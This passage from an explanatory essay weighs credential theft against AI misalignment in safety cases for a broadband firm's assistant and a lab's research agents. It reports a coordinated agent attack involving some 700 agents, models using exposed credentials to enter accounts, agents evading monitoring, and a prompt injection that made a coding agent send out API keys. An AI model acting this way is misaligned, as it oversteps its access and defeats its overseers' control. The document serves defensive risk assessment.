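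Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a similar argument to a wider audience on October 10. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and starts with containment. Constantin (2026) explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that the proposal doesn't assume models are malicious. Any capable insider can make a mistake, and an attacker can compromise one.

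Nadella proposes seven principles:

- No important outcome depends on a single model, and no model checks its own work.
- Every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- The company continually tests the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks.
- The company can decide for itself what a model may access and do.
- Audits don't rely on the model under review.
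- The company assumes the model is compromised, and an authorized person can stop it in the middle of a task.
- After a failure, the company promptly tells the people affected and shares what it learned.

In November, Nadella told an audience in Sydney that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares this to a bank, where brilliance alone doesn't give an analyst authority over the treasury account.

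The broadband company could use most of these principles as headings in its safety case. Nadella also says that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. But the emergency brake works only if the person using it is authorized. A thief with an authorized person's login might switch the assistant off, or lock the real operator out while the assistant sends false refunds. The list doesn't directly address this threat. Microsoft sells identity and security products, so it would benefit if companies followed the advice.

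### The case for starting with the model

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies methods for managing risky employees to AI. It calls conventional cybersecurity necessary against outside attacks, but says it "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders". On this view, companies already have staff and standards for protecting keys, so a safety case can cite that work and new effort can go to the model. A thief can also usually reach only what the stolen credential opens, while a misaligned agent keeps the access it needs for its job and may look for ways around each control.

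Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares "spies", employees who work against their AI company, with "schemers", models that secretly do the same. It gives guesses of an 80% chance of spies and a 25% chance of schemers before AI makes human workers obsolete. It describes schemers as probably the more serious problem if both appear.

Copies of a model may be more likely to collude than a company's employees are. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees would be spies, so a randomly chosen colleague will probably be honest. But if one copy of a model is scheming, other copies may well be too, so asking one to check another's work is weak protection. The company does have an advantage over schemers because it can erase a model's memory and test it again many times. Catching one schemer could also reveal a lot about the others, whereas catching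 one spy may reveal little about other spies.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, draws a much stronger conclusion from it. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. The scale of their cooperation surprised her, as did how often agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something. In August she wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin with control of the AI company. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company.

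Cotra had access to evidence that few outsiders have seen, so her alarm deserves some weight. But "more than halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Her forecast is also limited to what agents will be able to do, and she presents the separate question of whether they will try with less confidence.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warns against concluding that alignment training doesn't work. In a comment reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, he says he suspects OpenAI gave some of the models no such training, though he isn't sure the training would have prevented the attack.

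The weak point in the model-first position is its assumption that someone else is dealing with credential theft. LiteLLM had ordinary security procedures available and still left a leaked key active for months. Even a company that worries mainly about Cotra's scenario should want good evidence about credentials, because a hidden group of agents would need computers to run on and accounts to run under. A complete record of who holds which permissions would make such a group harder to hide.

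### The case for assessing both together

Thieves and misaligned agents often benefit from the same mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks, including one in which text planted in a code file caused Anthropic's coding agent to read secrets such as API keys and send them to an outsider. The product normally asked a person to approve commands that could send data out, but it had mistakenly exempted one. The model followed the planted text, the permission rule allowed the command, and the agent had access to the keys. Separate teams for model safety and key storage might each have thought the other was responsible.

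*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker et al., July 2026) supports joint work on problems common to both threats. One of its priorities is to study how an attacker could direct an AI system to attack the computers that host it. Gekker and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of this work would also help if the model attacked without direction.

Their rankings come from a small group. After five initial interviews, 14 workshop participants rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and researchers counted existing work on each project. The five ratings became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the one below it. The study then calculated:

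cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 (third) | 0.03 (not in the top ten) |
| Studying AI attacks on host systems | 29.13 (not in the top ten) | 0.65 (fifth) |

The exact ranks don't mean much. If all 14 participants rated permissions, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised its average by about 6.4 points and moved permissions to first place. A change from 5 to 4 would have moved it to fifth.

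The experts gave the low score of 0.03 to developing permission frameworks for the whole field, which would take a lot of effort, duplicate existing work, or both. Restricting permissions could still be worthwhile for the broadband company, because narrowing one assistant's database token might take only an afternoon.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Besides the author whose company sells oversight tools, three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories. Two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff helped design the study, and specifications for top-level security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses all this, and independent reviewers at RAND, the research institute that co-produced it, checked for bias. The remark about undirected attacks depends less on the ratings, because readers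 can compare it with what happened in July.

A joint assessment could lead the company to count a control against both threats when it works against only one. The company can avoid this by stating separately what the evidence shows about each threat, within a single safety case like the one Bloomfield and colleagues outline.

A shared control can also fail against both threats at once, so the company should test the controls it relies on most against both.

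### How much worse misalignment would have to be

A simple calculation shows when each threat deserves more attention. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of the assistant's keys leaks, and thieves abuse half of the keys that leak. The yearly chance of a harmful theft is:

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

Suppose the chance of credential theft is 5% a year and the chance of serious misalignment is 1% a year. If a theft costs $100,000, the expected harm from theft is $5,000 a year. Misalignment has the same expected harm if it costs $500,000, five times as much.

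This break-even point is the chance of theft divided by the chance of misalignment, and it moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Chance of a leak | Share abused | Chance of harmful theft | Chance of misalignment | How many times worse misalignment must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
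| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

In the last row, misalignment matters more even if each case does only slightly more than half the damage of a theft. By the same arithmetic, Redwood Research's guesses of 80% and 25% give a break-even point of 3.2. Those guesses cover disloyal employees over an unspecified number of years, so the company shouldn't use them for stolen keys.

Suppose the company can make only one improvement. It could halve the chance of a leak, halve the chance of misalignment, or limit what the assistant's account can do, which would reduce the damage from either threat by 40%.

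| Improvement | Expected harm from theft | Expected harm from misalignment | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Halve the chance of a leak | $2,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Halve the chance of misalignment | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Cap the account | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The cap is the best choice here, although it does less against each threat than the improvement aimed at that threat. If misalignment cost $2 million, capping the account and halving the chance of misalignment would be equally good. The expected harm from misalignment would be $20,000 a year, the total would be $25,000, and either measure would reduce that total to $15,000. If misalignment cost any more, the company should work on the model first.

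The cap also loses its advantage if a capable agent can get around it. If the cap reduced the damage from misalignment by only 10%, the total in the original example would be $7,500, the same as for the other two improvements. The model-first argument is strongest here, because the value of the cap depends on how the model behaves when it reaches a limit.

Expected harm is also the same for five losses of $100,000 as for one loss of $500,000. A small firm might survive the five smaller losses but go bankrupt from the large one, so it could reasonably give the large loss more weight.

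### Why incident counts can't supply the probabilities

It is tempting to replace the invented figures with counts of real incidents. Suppose that news reports describe 20 thefts of agents' keys in a year. If victims disclose half of all thefts, there were 40. If they disclose one in ten, there were 200. The company would also have to know how many agents were at risk:

| | 2,000 agents at risk | 100,000 agents at risk |
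| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims disclose half of thefts | 2% | 0.04% |
| Victims disclose one in ten | 10% | 0.2% |

The same 20 reports are therefore consistent with yearly chances that differ by a factor of 250. Redwood Research describes a similar problem with human spies. Investigators have caught some by setting traps, but they don't know how many they missed.

Incidents of misalignment are even harder to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 (one per participating agent) or as about 17,600 (one per recovered action). Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating the number of actions as proof of a rogue AI, and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The agents were also working together, so their actions were not independent failures.

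The count also grows as companies investigate further. When OpenAI reviewed its models' wider activity after the attack, it found that they had used publicly exposed credentials to enter a few more accounts during other evaluations. A count made a month earlier would have missed those cases, although they had already happened. New models also make old rates less useful, as Anthropic's sandbox tests showed.

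The company can still decide without knowing the exact probabilities. In the example with one improvement, the cap is the best choice unless either threat accounts for more than 80% of total expected harm, so the company only needs to judge whether one threat exceeds that share. It can improve its estimate for theft by recording how often it finds its own keys exposed and how often somebody tries to use a decoy key. For misalignment, it can run trials on its own tickets, though these provide little evidence about rare and serious failures.

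### A small firm's assistant and an AI laboratory's research agent

Suppose the broadband company is a small firm whose assistant can open one customer's record per ticket and refund up to $50. The company's safety case should look very different from that of an AI laboratory, which might use agents to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris describes a spectrum that runs from security against outsiders to security against insiders. Security against outsiders relies on fixed, automated limits that are supposed to hold whatever a user does. He thinks Facebook and Amazon's cloud service mostly treat their users this way. Security against insiders has to deal with people who need much wider access to do their jobs.

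The small firm can treat its assistant almost like an outsider. Fixed limits can prevent most of the serious harm the assistant could do, and the firm can't retrain the model, so most of its safety case should concern the surrounding software. The part about the model can be shorter, but it has to cover what the limits can't prevent, such as false records and misleading requests to the billing manager.

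Fixed limits are less useful at the laboratory. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris imagines a future AI company running perhaps 100,000 agents, each about 15 times as fast as a person. Together they would be equivalent to about 1.5 million people, and they would have permissions that a company would hesitate to give a new employee. Gekker and colleagues note that such agents have the broad access of insiders and can also act at the scale of outside attackers.

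Experience with earlier models may not be very reassuring either. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' ability. A laboratory should therefore give misalignment at least as much attention as theft in its safety case, and probably more. It still can't neglect theft, because a stolen key could give a foreign government or a criminal access to unreleased models.

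| | Small firm's assistant | Laboratory's research agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger from theft | Copied customer data, false refunds or a huge bill | Stolen research or models, or sabotage |
| Main danger from misalignment | False records and misleading requests | Hidden sabotage, or agents evading human control |
| What would shift attention toward credentials | A long-lived key that the firm can't replace, or signs that thieves are targeting it | Shared logins, or a break-in that the laboratory hasn't fully traced |
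| What would shift attention toward the model | Wider permissions, or false records found in a trial | Evidence that the model evades monitoring, or agents that write the monitoring software |

Good security work can change which threat needs more attention. If the small firm replaces its permanent keys with tokens that expire after an hour and caps every refund, theft becomes a smaller part of the remaining risk, and the firm may do better to work on the model for the next month. If it later connects the assistant to an employee's email account, both parts of the safety case need more work, because a thief would gain much more from the assistant's credentials and the model could do much more harm with them.

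A laboratory's safety case that is mainly about misalignment may still contain a lot of evidence about software. If agents write the code that monitors other agents, the laboratory has to show that the code works even if the model that wrote it is misaligned.
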